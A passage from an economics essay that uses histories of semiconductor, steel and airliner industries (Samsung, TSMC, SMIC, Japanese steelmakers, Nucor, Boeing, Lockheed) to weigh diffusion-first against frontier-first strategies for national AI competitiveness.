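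Irwin and Klenow found limited evidence that experience with one generation of chips carried over to the next, which is their most important result for a diffusion-first strategy. When they added the previous generation's output to the experience formula, with its own weight, the effect was economically meaningful in only two of seven cases. A 4K chip counted for about 0.36 of a 16K chip, and a 256K chip for about 0.13 of a 1M chip. The estimate for 16K experience applied to 64K was large but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the rest were negligible. The pattern of entry fits this, as seven firms that had not made DRAMs before entered at 64K while five experienced ones left. Because product cycles lasted three to five years, Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from subsidising the industry might not last long.

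So a country that makes a great many of today's chips gets good at making them, but gains only a small head start on the next generation. Similarly, an AI developer might learn to run its current model cheaply and find that little of this helps it train the next one. The analogy is loose, because an AI service might collect data that go into the next model, whereas a DRAM factory doesn't collect data that go into the next design.

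Irwin and Klenow had no data on research spending after production started, so some of what they call learning may come from engineers' work in the laboratory. When they also allowed for a steady fall in costs over time, the learning rate for 1M chips dropped from about 18 per cent to about 1 per cent, although the average over all generations barely moved. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), Hatch and Mowery found that yields improve because companies deliberately work on them, not as an incidental result of volume, and that some knowledge is lost when a company moves a new process from its development site to another factory.

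Goldberg and colleagues found more carry-over in contract chipmaking, where a company manufactures chips that its customers have designed. Using 17,089 survey responses from chip buyers between 2004 and 2019, they estimated a learning rate of 22 per cent. Output in a supplier's other technologies contributed 0.18 times as much to learning as output in the same technology, and output of the same technology abroad contributed 0.14 times as much. This is more favourable to diffusion, but their formula combines a supplier's newer and older technologies. The 0.18 therefore includes whatever a factory learns from advanced chips that helps it make older ones, while a diffusion-first strategy needs learning from older chips to help with advanced ones. Their data also identify the supplier's country but not the company, and they infer learning across borders partly from the low prices that latecomers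 charge when they enter, which they concede could also result from early subsidies.

### Samsung's nine years

Samsung's rise is hard to explain by accumulated production volume, because it started with so little. In 1983 it announced that it would make advanced DRAMs, although it had no technology of its own for them. *技術導入を通じて見た韓国半導体産業の発展メカニズム*, a Japanese-language study of the Korean industry, puts Samsung more than ten years behind the leaders then. It could process 25,000 three-inch wafers a month, a little over a quarter of the silicon area of the 50,000 four-inch wafers that an efficient plant handled.

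Samsung licensed a 64K DRAM design from Micron, a young American company, and manufacturing technology from Sharp in Japan, and it imported the machines. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years* reports that Samsung built its factory in six months instead of the usual two to three years, and that the 64K chip cut the gap with the United States and Japan from ten years to four. The three Korean conglomerates in the industry signed 22 technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985, according to Goldberg and colleagues, and bought American companies to gain access to their engineers.

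Samsung's catch-up rate was very high. Much of the know-how it needed was built into machines that anyone with enough money could buy, and the rest came from licences and experienced people. But copying alone would have left Samsung permanently some way behind the leaders.

In October 1986 the Korean government launched a joint research project on the next generations of DRAM. ETRI, the state electronics research institute at the centre of the project, dates its 4M chip to February 1989, its 16M chip to March 1991 and its 64M chip to June 1992. ETRI and Asia Business Daily's *From Kim Kwang-ho to Kim Ki-nam* both call the 64M chip the world's first, and the latter credits Samsung. Both sources are Korean, and Japanese firms were working on 64M chips at about the same time. But Samsung became the largest seller of DRAMs in 1992, so it was clearly among the leading DRAM makers.

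The lag had therefore fallen from over ten years to roughly zero in nine years. Production volume contributed, because Samsung learned to raise yields within each generation as it made more chips, and the sales helped to pay for the next generation. But Japanese firms had far more volume, with 80 per cent of the market in 1987, and still lost the lead five years later. This suggests that the benefits of cumulative output did not carry over strongly between generations. Samsung spent heavily on new factories even when prices were low, and the government paid for most of South Korea's semiconductor research through the 1980s.

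Samsung also had some luck. Under a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its chipmakers to cut output. Irwin and Klenow estimated that for 64K and 256K chips this had about the same effect as a 25 per cent rise in Japanese producers' costs, just as Samsung was trying to establish itself.

Samsung's c rose first, and its d had also risen by the early 1990s. Kim, a researcher at the University of Sussex, observed that Korean firms had reached the frontier in only a small range of products. A country can evidently catch up in one technology by concentrating its money there, without the broad industrial base that diffusion is supposed to build. South Korea's lead in memory has lasted, and Japan's last DRAM maker, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012.

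### TSMC and Intel

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the industry's best case for diffusion-first, because it grew by making other companies' chips in enormous numbers. It began in 1987 as a spin-off from a government laboratory that had learned chipmaking from the American company RCA. The Taiwanese government and Philips of the Netherlands put in $220 million, according to the Computer History Museum (2012). The Chip History Center describes a leased production line that could make circuit lines 3 to 2.5 microns wide. Intel's 8088 processor, from 1979, already had 3-micron lines, so TSMC started roughly eight years behind.

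TSMC designed no chips of its own, so customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor. It could also pool their orders. Shang-Yi Chiang, who ran TSMC's research for many years, explained the value of scale in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022). A modern production line needs about 300 different machines, some of which process 300 wafers an hour and others only three. If a company buys one of each, the slowest machine limits the line to three wafers an hour and the fast ones sit mostly idle. Adding a second slow machine doubles the output for a small extra cost. Chiang estimated that costs level off at 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month and thought a competitive factory needed at least 30,000. Large buyers also get their machines 15 to 20 per cent cheaper.

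High production volume also paid for research. Chiang estimated that developing a leading process takes a budget of at least $2 billion, which a company can afford only with revenue of about $40 billion. By his estimate, only TSMC, Intel and Samsung were that large. In 17 years at Hewlett-Packard, he had seen its chip laboratory repeatedly abandon one generation for a more advanced one, without finishing any or getting them into a factory, until the company gave up. A laboratory that aims for the frontier without production behind it can also fail.

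When Chiang arrived in 1997, TSMC had 120 people in research, and engineers elsewhere ignored its papers. The turning point came with the 0.13-micron generation, when the industry was replacing aluminium wiring with copper and needed a better insulating material. IBM and its partners, including TSMC's Taiwanese rival UMC, chose an insulator that they spread on the wafer as a liquid. TSMC had tried a similar liquid at 0.18 microns, and it had passed every laboratory test and then failed in mass production. Chiang therefore refused to use one again and bought a different material from Applied Materials, an American equipment maker. IBM's choice failed, and TSMC became the first company to ship chips with both copper and the new type of insulator.

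This is a real case of production improving the next generation, since the problem only appeared at high volume. But it is a small one, and Chiang called it luck. TSMC learned which material to avoid but didn't get better at inventing new ones. Chiang thought speed mattered more. A new generation took about six rounds of making test wafers, measuring them and trying again, and TSMC ran its research wafers day and night on three shifts while American companies used one. By his account, TSMC could therefore finish a generation in a year to a year and a half, while others took two years. Running research around the clock is research spending, which belongs in d in the model.

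Intel still led for most of the next 15 years, but then its 10-nanometre process ran years late. A 2013 Intel slide reproduced by TechPowerUp scheduled the process for 2015, and Intel eventually delayed the launch to late 2019. TSMC caught up in process technology in 2017, according to SemiWiki. By 2018 it was shipping large volumes of 7-nanometre chips, which were roughly comparable to Intel's 10-nanometre ones. Stratechery's *Intel and the Danger of Integration* predicted at the time that AMD, which would use TSMC's 7-nanometre process, would lead Intel by at least 18 months. In 2020 Intel announced a six-month delay to its own 7-nanometre process and lost around $50 billion in market value, according to South China Morning Post's *How a decision 15 years ago contributed to Intel’s fall from grace*.

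Intel would have had a comparable process about three years before TSMC if it had kept to its plan. This suggests that Intel's delay caused the change of leader in 2018, while TSMC's steady progress put it close enough to benefit. Chiang said modestly that TSMC had done nothing special but had avoided big mistakes. He partly blamed an Intel rule called "copy exact", under which factories reproduced the research line's equipment and recipes and never changed them. The rule lowered risk, but it kept Intel from adopting better machines a year later, as TSMC did.

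Intel also missed the mobile market. It declined to make the processor for the first iPhone, and TSMC later won Apple's business. A former Intel employee, writing for SemiWiki, attributes TSMC's success there to years of learning from its customers. Mobile orders let TSMC spread the cost of each new process over far more chips than Intel's computer business provided.

TSMC's c was high at the start, and its d rose from the 0.13-micron generation onwards. Volume contributed to that rise more through revenue than through experience. But UMC, which had the same business model and also earned money from wide use, was level with TSMC in the 1990s and fell behind after its own mistake at 0.13 microns.

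### Liang Mong-song and the movement of engineers

Chiang admitted that some of TSMC's early problems were easier to solve because he had already dealt with them at Hewlett-Packard, though he said he took no documents with him. Even a company that guards its documents can't remove what its engineers know. Liang Mong-song's career shows how much knowledge one engineer can take to another company.

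Liang studied at Berkeley under Chenming Hu, whose team later invented the FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin that leaks less current. He spent about 17 years at TSMC, where he was one of its senior research managers, and left in 2009. After teaching at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, he joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, arguing that he had passed on trade secrets, and Taiwanese courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. By then Samsung had skipped a generation in its contract chipmaking business and gone straight to 14-nanometre FinFETs, which it began mass-producing in early 2015, some months before TSMC's equivalent. Samsung won part of Apple's next order.

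In October 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC was then struggling to make good 28-nanometre chips, but it began volume production at 14 nanometres in late 2019. In December 2020 Liang offered to resign after SMIC appointed Chiang, his former superior at TSMC, as vice-chairman without consulting him. In his letter, Liang wrote that he and a team of about 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, a job that normally takes ten or more. He stayed, and Chiang left within a year.

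One man does not deserve all the credit for these advances, since Samsung already had a strong research organisation and SMIC had money and government support. Still, the timing suggests that hiring a few people from the leader can raise c quickly. Knowing which approaches fail is especially valuable because it saves a follower whole rounds of test wafers.

Advocates of diffusion-first also expect widespread use of a technology to build capability partly through engineers. But Liang learned his trade in the research department of the company that was becoming the leader, not by installing chips in products. Most of the engineers who moved the technical frontier from one company to another had worked at or near it. This suggests that a large workforce skilled in using a technology is a poor substitute for a smaller one that has built it.

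### SMIC without the newest machines

China has supported a domestic chip industry since the 1960s, with disappointing results for most of that time. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that built one without substantial foreign technology. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were American allies and had better access to that technology than China did. Goldberg and colleagues also draw on work by the political scientist John Minnich, who argued that until the 2010s China had too little final demand for chips to bargain for technology, because so many of the chips it bought went into exports. As its own market grew, foreign firms had more reason to share. Diffusion can therefore raise c by enlarging the home market and so increasing a country's bargaining power, provided foreign governments allow the exchange.

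By the 2000s Chinese factories were good at making older chips. In the survey that Goldberg and colleagues used, every order from China between 2005 and 2008 had a yield above 75 per cent, compared with 89 per cent of orders from Taiwan. Taiwan's share was probably lower because it was making the newest generations of chips, which always start with more defects.

SMIC, founded in Shanghai in 2000, had more trouble with the newest generations of chips, and its main obstacle is now lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern on the wafer with light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The newest use extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres, which can print much finer lines in one pass. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these newest machines. SMIC ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never let ASML deliver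 it. The United States put SMIC on its trade blacklist in December 2020 and restricted exports of many other kinds of advanced chipmaking equipment in October 2022.

SMIC found a partial workaround. A factory with older machines can split a fine pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another, but each extra pass takes time and adds another chance of misalignment. SMIC reached 7 nanometres this way, as TSMC had at first. The table shows when each company's process reached volume production or, for SMIC, a widely sold product.

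| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometres | 2011 | 2015 | about 4 years |
| 16/14 nanometres | 2015 | late 2019 | over 4 years |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | 2023 | about 5 years |
| 5 nanometres | 2020 | its late-2025 process fell short | over 5 years |

The 7-nanometre figure is debatable, because a simple cryptocurrency-mining chip had used an early version of SMIC's process by 2022. Either way, SMIC was no closer to the leader in 2025 than in 2015, despite Liang's arrival and large public subsidies.

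SMIC's latest known process, N+3, appeared in the Kirin 9030 processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, by TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found that N+3 falls well short of the circuit density of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC made it with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools. It also reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found N+3 about as dense as processes that, unlike N+3, use extreme ultraviolet machines, with some metal lines closer together than those in Intel's newest processor. On overall transistor density, however, Tom's Hardware puts N+3 38 per cent behind the Intel process, 18A. TSMC had meanwhile moved on to 3 nanometres and then 2.

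Defects may be the larger problem. A common approximation for yield is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of serious defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With an invented D of 0.5, a phone chip of one square centimetre has a yield of 61 per cent, and a chip of six square centimetres has a yield of 5 per cent. Chipmakers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, but large chips still suffer much more from a difficult process. For this reason TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged N+3 unsuitable for data-centre AI processors, though good enough for phones.

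SMIC is doing well as a business. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was a record $3.19 billion, with 90.8 per cent coming from customers in China, according to Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, in the state-run Global Times. It could process about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month and used 97.3 per cent of that capacity. It was the world's second-largest dedicated contract chipmaker by 2025 sales, according to 文 (2026), *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*. Calculations in 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) put its average revenue at about $1,008 per wafer, low enough to suggest that most of its output is still older technology.

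SMIC has advanced from 14 nanometres to N+3 since the American blacklisting, so its own-innovation rate is above zero. Its catch-up rate has almost certainly fallen, because it can't buy the leaders' machines as Samsung could in 1983. The industry observers whom Ma quotes expect much greater breakthroughs within three years, as Chinese makers of equipment and materials improve together. A state newspaper has an incentive to sound optimistic, but the mechanism is plausible, since Chinese factories that need substitutes give those makers a large market. It would mean that cutting off c had led China to put more into d. For that to close the gap, Chinese companies would have to develop a working extreme ultraviolet machine or a good alternative. Making more of the older chips funds that research but contributes little to it directly.

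## Steel: Japan, South Korea, the American minimills and China

SMIC's main handicap is that nobody will sell it a machine it needs. Steelmakers trying to catch up had less trouble, because the companies that built furnaces and rolling mills sold them to almost anyone who could pay. Japan caught up this way in the 1950s and 1960s, South Korea followed in the 1970s, and China now makes more than half the world's steel. In the United States, Nucor started as a small company making some of the cheapest steel on the market and eventually became the country's largest producer.

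### Three kinds of furnace

Most steel starts as iron ore, which a blast furnace turns into molten pig iron. Pig iron contains too much carbon, so a second furnace burns most of it off. Until the 1950s the second furnace was usually an open-hearth furnace, in which burning fuel heated a shallow bath of iron and scrap for about six hours. The basic oxygen furnace, which an Austrian company first used commercially in 1952, blows pure oxygen onto the molten iron. The burning carbon supplies the heat, and a batch takes about 45 minutes. An electric arc furnace melts scrap with an electric current and needs no blast furnace. Integrated mills have their own blast furnaces, while minimills are smaller and melt scrap in electric furnaces.

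### Why Japan had the newer furnaces

Japan made 6.5 million tons of steel in 1951 and 41 million in 1965, when only the United States and the Soviet Union made more, according to Resources' *Steel Is Where You Make It in Japan*. Japanese companies built their new steelworks beside deep water, where large ships could deliver ore from an average of about 5,500 miles away. They signed dozens of technology agreements with foreign firms, about half of them American, and bought much of their equipment from the United States, the country they were catching up with.

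*Technology Adoption, Learning by Doing, and Productivity* (Nakamura and Ohashi, 2005) uses yearly records from 66 plants that made about 90 per cent of Japan's steel. The table adds together the paper's figures for large and small firms and compares them with approximate shares from American industry statistics.

| Year | Japanese output (million tons) | Japan: open hearth | Japan: oxygen | United States: oxygen |
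|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 11.1 | 87% | 4% | under 1% |
| 1960 | 19.2 | 76% | 14% | 3% |
| 1962 | 23.6 | 54% | 36% | 6% |
| 1964 | 34.1 | 38% | 52% | 12% |
| 1966 | 41.3 | 18% | 72% | 25% |
| 1968 | 58.9 | 8% | 83% | 37% |

Fast growth explains most of the difference. Suppose a country never closes an old furnace but uses oxygen furnaces for every addition. After a while, the oxygen share will be

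1 − (output at the start ÷ output now).

If Japan had kept all its older furnaces and used oxygen furnaces only for the growth in output between 1957 and 1968, oxygen furnaces would have made 81 per cent of its steel by 1968, very close to the real figure. American output grew by only 20 per cent over about two decades, according to *Technology and Steel Industry Competitiveness* (1980), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, so the same policy would have given the United States an oxygen share of 17 per cent. Japan did also cut its open-hearth output from about 16 million tons in 1961 to 4 million in 1968, but it could have had a mostly modern industry without closing any open hearths.

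Tarr (1980), in *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Technology Across Nations*, defended American managers against the many economists who accused them of complacency. A company that already owns an open hearth has spent the money, so it should scrap the furnace only if the savings in running costs pay for a new one. Tarr cited an estimate that oxygen furnaces saved at most $1.10 a ton, in 1968 dollars, for an investment of $18 a ton. The savings would take more than 16 years to cover the investment even without interest, so replacing a good open hearth made sense only at an interest rate of about 2 per cent or less. For new capacity, however, Tarr concluded that nobody should have built an open hearth after 1956.

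Tarr then divided the growth in each country's oxygen steel by the growth in all its steel. Among 28 countries, the United States had the highest ratio both for 1956–64 (132 per cent) and for 1964–74 (356 per cent). The ratio favours industries that barely grow, because replacing an old furnace increases oxygen steel without increasing total steel. It also leaves out the open hearths that American companies built in the early 1950s, shortly before the oxygen furnace was proven. Still, Tarr's point about replacement is persuasive, and it means that a leader can make a series of individually sensible decisions and still end up with older plant than its rivals.

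*The Diffusion of Innovation among Steel Firms* (Oster, 1982) found that larger American steel companies also adopted the oxygen furnace more slowly than smaller ones. Because plants owned by the same company often differed widely, Oster compared individual plants belonging to several large producers, estimating how much an oxygen furnace raised productivity and then using a statistical model of each plant's chance of adopting one. Sunk costs can't fully explain why the larger firms were slower, because the smaller firms had old furnaces too.

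In 1980 OTA described American steel plants as generally older, smaller and less efficient than those of some foreign competitors. It said Japan had been the world's lowest-cost producer since the early 1960s.

### What the Japanese mills learned

MITI, the trade ministry, negotiated with the patent holder and licensed the new furnace for the whole Japanese steel industry for $1.4 million. Nakamura and Ohashi cite an estimate that this came to 0.36 cents per ton of steel, while North American firms faced royalties of 15 to 25 cents or more. They think the low fee explains why Japanese firms switched so quickly. It must have helped, but even a 25-cent royalty would have left most of the $1.10 saving, so growth was probably the more important reason.

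Steel plants became less productive when they switched to oxygen furnaces, because their old skills no longer applied. Nakamura and Ohashi measured a plant's experience by how much steel it had already made in each type of furnace. They estimated that each doubling of experience raised output from the same furnaces, labour and fuel by about 37 per cent in open hearths and 16 per cent in oxygen furnaces. They found no sign that a plant learned from other plants, even those of the same company. When a plant adopted oxygen furnaces, its productivity fell by at least 14 per cent and took about three years to recover. A less cautious method gave a fall of 58 per cent.

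The more productive plants switched first, usually just after their open hearths had reached peak productivity. The leapfrogging theory of Brezis and colleagues would suggest the opposite, since it assumes that experienced producers stay with the technology they know.

Nakamura and Ohashi also simulated what would have happened if the plants had added open hearths instead of basic oxygen furnaces. In the simulation, output grew by 2.3 per cent a year instead of 15.2 per cent. This exaggerates the importance of the basic oxygen furnace, because they kept furnace capacity in tons the same, although an open hearth took eight times as long to process a batch. Companies would surely have built more open hearths. The main conclusion, that the new furnace contributed a great deal, is still reasonable.

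Ohashi (2004), in *Learning by Doing, Export Subsidies, and Industry Growth*, estimated a learning rate above 20 per cent in Japanese steel and found that little of the knowledge spread between firms, probably because workers rarely changed employer. These conditions are nearly ideal for a subsidy, since a company keeps almost all of what it learns from each extra ton it makes for export. Yet the export subsidies did not help the industry grow, according to a summary of the paper quoted in *Quotation of the Day* (2017) on Cafe Hayek, a blog hostile to industrial policy.

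Elbaum takes a more favourable view of government help in *A Long, Contingent Path to Comparative Advantage*. Some mixture of subsidies, trade protection and military demand kept the Japanese industry going from 1900 to 1960, and Elbaum argues that this support made an important contribution despite many mistakes. This is compatible with Ohashi's finding, because Ohashi tested one policy in an industry the state had already supported for half a century.

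*Comparative productivity of Japanese and U.S. steel producers, 1958–1993* (Lieberman and Johnson, 1999) compares the two countries' integrated steelmakers using firm-level data. In the later decades of that period, the Japanese firms produced more per worker, mainly because they had invested more. But the American firms kept a small advantage in multi-factor productivity, which compares output with labour, capital and other inputs together. Japan may have invested too much, since its extra furnaces and mills raised output by less than their cost would suggest.

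In the catch-up model, Japan's c was very high because it could buy what the leaders used. Its d also rose because Japanese companies developed a system for recovering the gas from oxygen furnaces and adopted continuous casting, which saves energy. By the mid-1970s, only Finland cast a larger share of its steel this way. But the furnace that contributed most to Japan's rise, the oxygen furnace, came from Austria.

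### Nucor and the American minimills

Nucor made steel joists for buildings. In 1969 it began producing its own steel at a small electric-furnace mill in South Carolina, and it soon also sold bars to other companies. Reinforcing bar, which strengthens concrete, is about the easiest steel to sell, because buyers care little about its surface or the traces of copper that scrap leaves in it. Sheet for cars and appliances is much harder to make. A sheet mill also had to be enormous, because conventional casters produced slabs 20 centimetres thick or more, which took a long line of machines to roll into sheet.

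In 1989 Nucor opened a mill in Crawfordsville, Indiana, that cast slabs about five centimetres thick. These needed far less rolling, so a much smaller mill could make sheet at a profit. SMS, a German equipment maker, had developed the caster and would have sold it to any of the large steelmakers, but they already owned conventional sheet mills and had less to gain. Nucor took the risk of running it commercially first. Its early sheet was not good enough for the visible parts of cars, so Nucor sold to less demanding customers while it improved the quality.

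Nucor is the strongest example in steel of the benefits of starting at the low end. Selling bars brought in revenue, and running electric furnaces gave it useful skills, although the key machine came from outside the company. Nucor took 20 years to move from bars to sheet, but the sheet market it entered in 1989 was much the same as the one it had been unable to enter in 1969.

Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), in *Reallocation and Technology*, measured how minimills affected productivity across the American steel industry, using census records of individual plants from 1963 to 2002. They corrected for differences in the prices that plants charged and paid, because a mill that makes expensive sheet can otherwise look more productive than it is. After this correction, minimills were about 7.5 per cent more productive than integrated mills on average, and productivity in the whole industry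 rose by 22 per cent.

| Source of the increase | Share |
|---|---|
| Output moved from integrated mills to minimills | 23% |
| Minimills became more productive | 28% |
| Output moved from weaker integrated mills to stronger ones | 30% |
| Individual integrated mills improved | 19% |

About half of the increase therefore came directly from minimills, although the share is 44 per cent in another of the paper's calculations. In the paper's abstract, the displacement of integrated mills accounts for a third of the increase rather than 23 per cent. Minimills probably caused much of the 30 per cent as well. Their share of the country's hot-rolled bar output rose from 24 per cent in 1977 to 81 per cent in 2002, and they drove out the integrated mills that competed with them in bar. The integrated mills that survived mostly made sheet and had been more productive to begin with. By 2002 they were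 as productive on average as minimills.

The minimills' own gains came almost entirely from improvements within plants, not from better plants replacing worse ones. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker see this as a sign that minimills learned from practice, particularly how to make better steel, though their data can't separate learning from other technical progress. This is evidence that work at the low end raised d, though slowly. In 1997, eight years after Crawfordsville opened, minimills still made only about 15 per cent of the country's hot-rolled sheet.

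The minimills also meet most of the conditions that Brezis and colleagues set for overtaking a leader. The electric furnace at first looked unsuitable for good steel, and experience with blast furnaces was little use in running it, but it eventually proved better for a large part of the market. Wages mattered less than in their theory, because integrated mills paid about 6 per cent more, which raised their total costs by only 1.2 per cent. The minimills gained more from needing much less capital.

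America's recovery also shows that a follower's lead need not last. Steelmaking productivity grew faster in the United States than in Japan in the 1990s and 2000s, according to a Brookings report cited in NVCC's open textbook *Industries and Services*.

### South Korea and China

South Korea founded its state steel company, now called POSCO, in 1968, after foreign lenders doubted that such a poor country needed an integrated mill. POSCO opened its first works at Pohang in 1973 with Japanese money, equipment and engineers, and used oxygen furnaces from the start. In 1980 OTA already listed South Korea as an increasingly competitive producer. By the late 1990s POSCO was the largest steelmaker in the world.

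The government was promoting several heavy industries at the time. Choi and Levchenko (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, found that the firms it subsidised grew faster than those it never subsidised for 30 years after the subsidies ended. They attribute this to learning by doing and to firms' difficulty in borrowing. This is stronger support for subsidies than Ohashi found in Japan, but the study measured growth, and a company can grow for decades without leading its field in technology.

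China followed a similar course on a much larger scale. In 1978 it agreed with Nippon Steel to build a modern works at Baoshan, near Shanghai, which started production in 1985. China became the largest steel producer in 1996, and in 2024 it made about a billion tonnes, just over half the world's output.

China learned to make steel in volume long before it could make some of the difficult grades. In 2016, when it was already making half the world's steel, its premier complained that the country could not make a good ballpoint pen. Chinese pen makers imported the steel for the tips, which has to be easy to cut very precisely and still resist wear. Taiyuan, a state-owned steelmaker, produced a suitable grade the following year. The delay suggests that making ordinary steel in volume does not automatically lead to making the difficult kinds. Nobody had put much effort into pen steel because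 the market was tiny, and once a company did, it succeeded quickly.

Electrical steel, used in transformers and motors, is a harder test because its magnetic properties depend on closely guarded recipes. People took some of this knowledge from one company to another, as they did in chips. A former POSCO engineer, on trial in South Korea for selling a method for making transformer steel to Baosteel, which runs the Baoshan works, said the method had originally belonged to Nippon Steel. Nippon Steel sued POSCO in 2012, and POSCO paid 30 billion yen to settle in 2015. By 2021 Nippon Steel was suing Baosteel over patents on motor steel, and also Toyota, one of Nippon Steel's most important customers, for buying from Baosteel.

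China is therefore at or near the frontier in some of the hardest grades, but it still depends on imports for others, such as some of the purest steels for bearings and tools. In 2023 its steel imports averaged about $1,660 a tonne and its exports about $940. Prices reflect the mix of products as well as their quality, but the gap would probably be smaller if China led in every grade.

### When the frontier moves slowly

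Steel followers had time to catch up because the frontier hardly moved. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker note that American mills shipped very similar products in the 1960s and in 2002. They report that productivity rose 22 per cent over 39 years, or about 0.5 per cent a year, in what they describe as one of the country's fastest-improving manufacturing industries.

In the catch-up model, suppose a follower invents nothing but absorbs technology fast enough to close half of any gap in five years if the leader stands still. Then c is about 0.14, and the follower's long-run position depends on g as follows.

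| Frontier growth a year | Leader's level ÷ follower's | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (about the rate in American steel) | 1.04 | 7.1 years |
| 10% | 1.72 | 5.4 years |
| 100% (the illustrative rate for AI used earlier) | 8.2 | 2.1 years |

In steel, a follower seven years behind the leader is only 4 per cent less productive, which it can easily make up with lower wages or a better port. If the AI frontier grew at 100 per cent a year, a follower equally good at absorbing technology would be only two years behind, but the leader would be eight times as capable. To get within 4 per cent of that leader by copying alone, the follower would have to close half of any gap in about nine days. Cheap labour or a large home market could not make up for an eightfold gap as they did for the small one in steel, at least in tasks that need the best model.

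Steel's followers could also buy the most advanced equipment. A furnace embodies most of what its designers know, and an engineer can learn to run it in a few years. In AI, published methods and open-weight models play a similar role and keep c high. But equipment makers profit when their customers catch up with one another, so SMS wanted to sell its newest caster to everyone. A frontier AI developer competes with the companies that would copy its model, so it may not release its best one. American export controls also restrict sales of the best chips.

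Old capital burdened the American steel leaders because their furnaces lasted for decades and their market was growing slowly. AI developers replace their chips within several years, and the leaders are expanding fastest. If a company doubles its stock of chips every year, at least half of its chips are always less than a year old. In this respect the American AI companies look more like the Japanese steelmakers of the 1960s than like the American steelmakers. A follower that can't buy as many new chips has to run its old ones for longer.

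The comparison would favour diffusion-first more if AI progress slowed sharply before anyone reached transformative AI. Followers could then learn most of what the leaders knew, and wide use, low costs and good engineers would matter more. A government that chose diffusion for this reason would be betting that frontier progress will slow.

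## Airliners: Airbus, Mitsubishi and COMAC

Steelmakers could buy a modern furnace and learn to run it within a few years, but nobody sells the ability to create a modern airliner. An airliner has about three million parts, roughly a hundred times as many as a car. Production skill means making and assembling those parts accurately and cheaply. System integration means deciding what each part must do, getting them all to work together in any condition the aircraft might meet, and proving this to a regulator. The regulator then issues a type certificate, which the aircraft needs before airlines can carry passengers in it.

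Europe's Airbus learned both to certify airliners and to build them in large numbers, and it overtook Boeing. Mitsubishi had decades of production experience but gave up on its airliner before it was certified. COMAC, China's state-owned planemaker, has a certified aircraft and plenty of orders at home, but it builds few aircraft and depends on imported engines.

### The Comet and the 707

The British firm de Havilland was the first company to sell a jet airliner, but it lost its lead. Its Comet flew in July 1949 and carried its first paying passengers in 1952, six years before the Boeing 707. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Cracks had spread from the corners of openings in the metal skin. The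 Comet stayed out of airline service for four years, and most early jet orders went to the 707 and the Douglas DC-8. De Havilland built only 114 Comets, according to Key.Aero's *de Havilland DH106 Comet*.

Airline service had exposed a fault that de Havilland's tests had missed. But the British published what they found, so Boeing and Douglas could learn from the crashes without bearing the losses. The Comet might have lost anyway, since the early version carried about 40 people and the 707 could carry 124 in first class.

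Boeing's advantage came largely from military work. According to Fortune's *The selling of the 707* (1957), almost all of Boeing's $1 billion of sales in 1956 were military, and over 80 per cent of its 80,000 employees worked on military projects. It had built about 1,400 B-47 jet bombers. It had not made money on a civil aircraft for more than 20 years. Its last airliner, the Stratocruiser, had lost $13.5 million, though according to Air & Space the military tanker based on it more than covered the loss.

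Boeing itself paid for the 707's prototype, though, because a bill to fund a jet prototype died in Congress and the Air Force at first refused to pay for a jet tanker to refuel its bombers. Boeing spent $16 million on an aircraft that could become either a tanker or an airliner, as it recounts in *KC-135 marks 70 years in flight* (2026). This was more than ten times its average annual profit in the late 1940s. When the Air Force asked for 200 jet tankers, Douglas and Lockheed had only designs on paper, while Boeing had an aircraft to show. The Air Force ordered 29 tankers from Boeing, according to the Air Force's Air Mobility Command.

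The military thus acted as a launch customer, committing to new aircraft early and carrying part of the risk. It bought demanding aircraft in modest numbers and paid enough to keep thousands of engineers working on large jets. Douglas had the stronger civil business. It had built airliners since 1934, except during the war, and airlines trusted it more than any of its rivals. But its executives acknowledged that little of their jet experience applied to the DC-8, and Boeing's 707 outsold it. Far fewer passengers had flown in Boeing's aircraft, but its experience was more relevant to the next generation.

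A launch customer can also hurt the manufacturer. In 1933 Boeing promised its first 60 model 247 airliners to United Air Lines, then its sister company. Rival airlines couldn't get as many 247s as they wanted, so they went to Douglas, which built the DC-2 and then the DC-3 for them.

### Learning and forgetting at Lockheed

Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, shows how production skill can decline. Lockheed delivered 250 of them from 1972 onwards, at a heavy loss, and then left the airliner business. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's records of the labour used on each aircraft. The hours per aircraft fell steeply at first, then rose again in the mid-1970s, when airlines ordered fewer aircraft and Lockheed slowed the line. On an ordinary learning curve, they would have kept falling as the total grew.

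Benkard explained this with a stock of experience that wears away:

experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + aircraft built last month

Lockheed therefore kept only about 61 per cent of its experience from one year to the next (0.96 to the power of 12). Workers left or moved to other jobs when output fell, and those who stayed did each task less often. Each doubling of the stock of experience cut labour per aircraft by 35 to 40 per cent.

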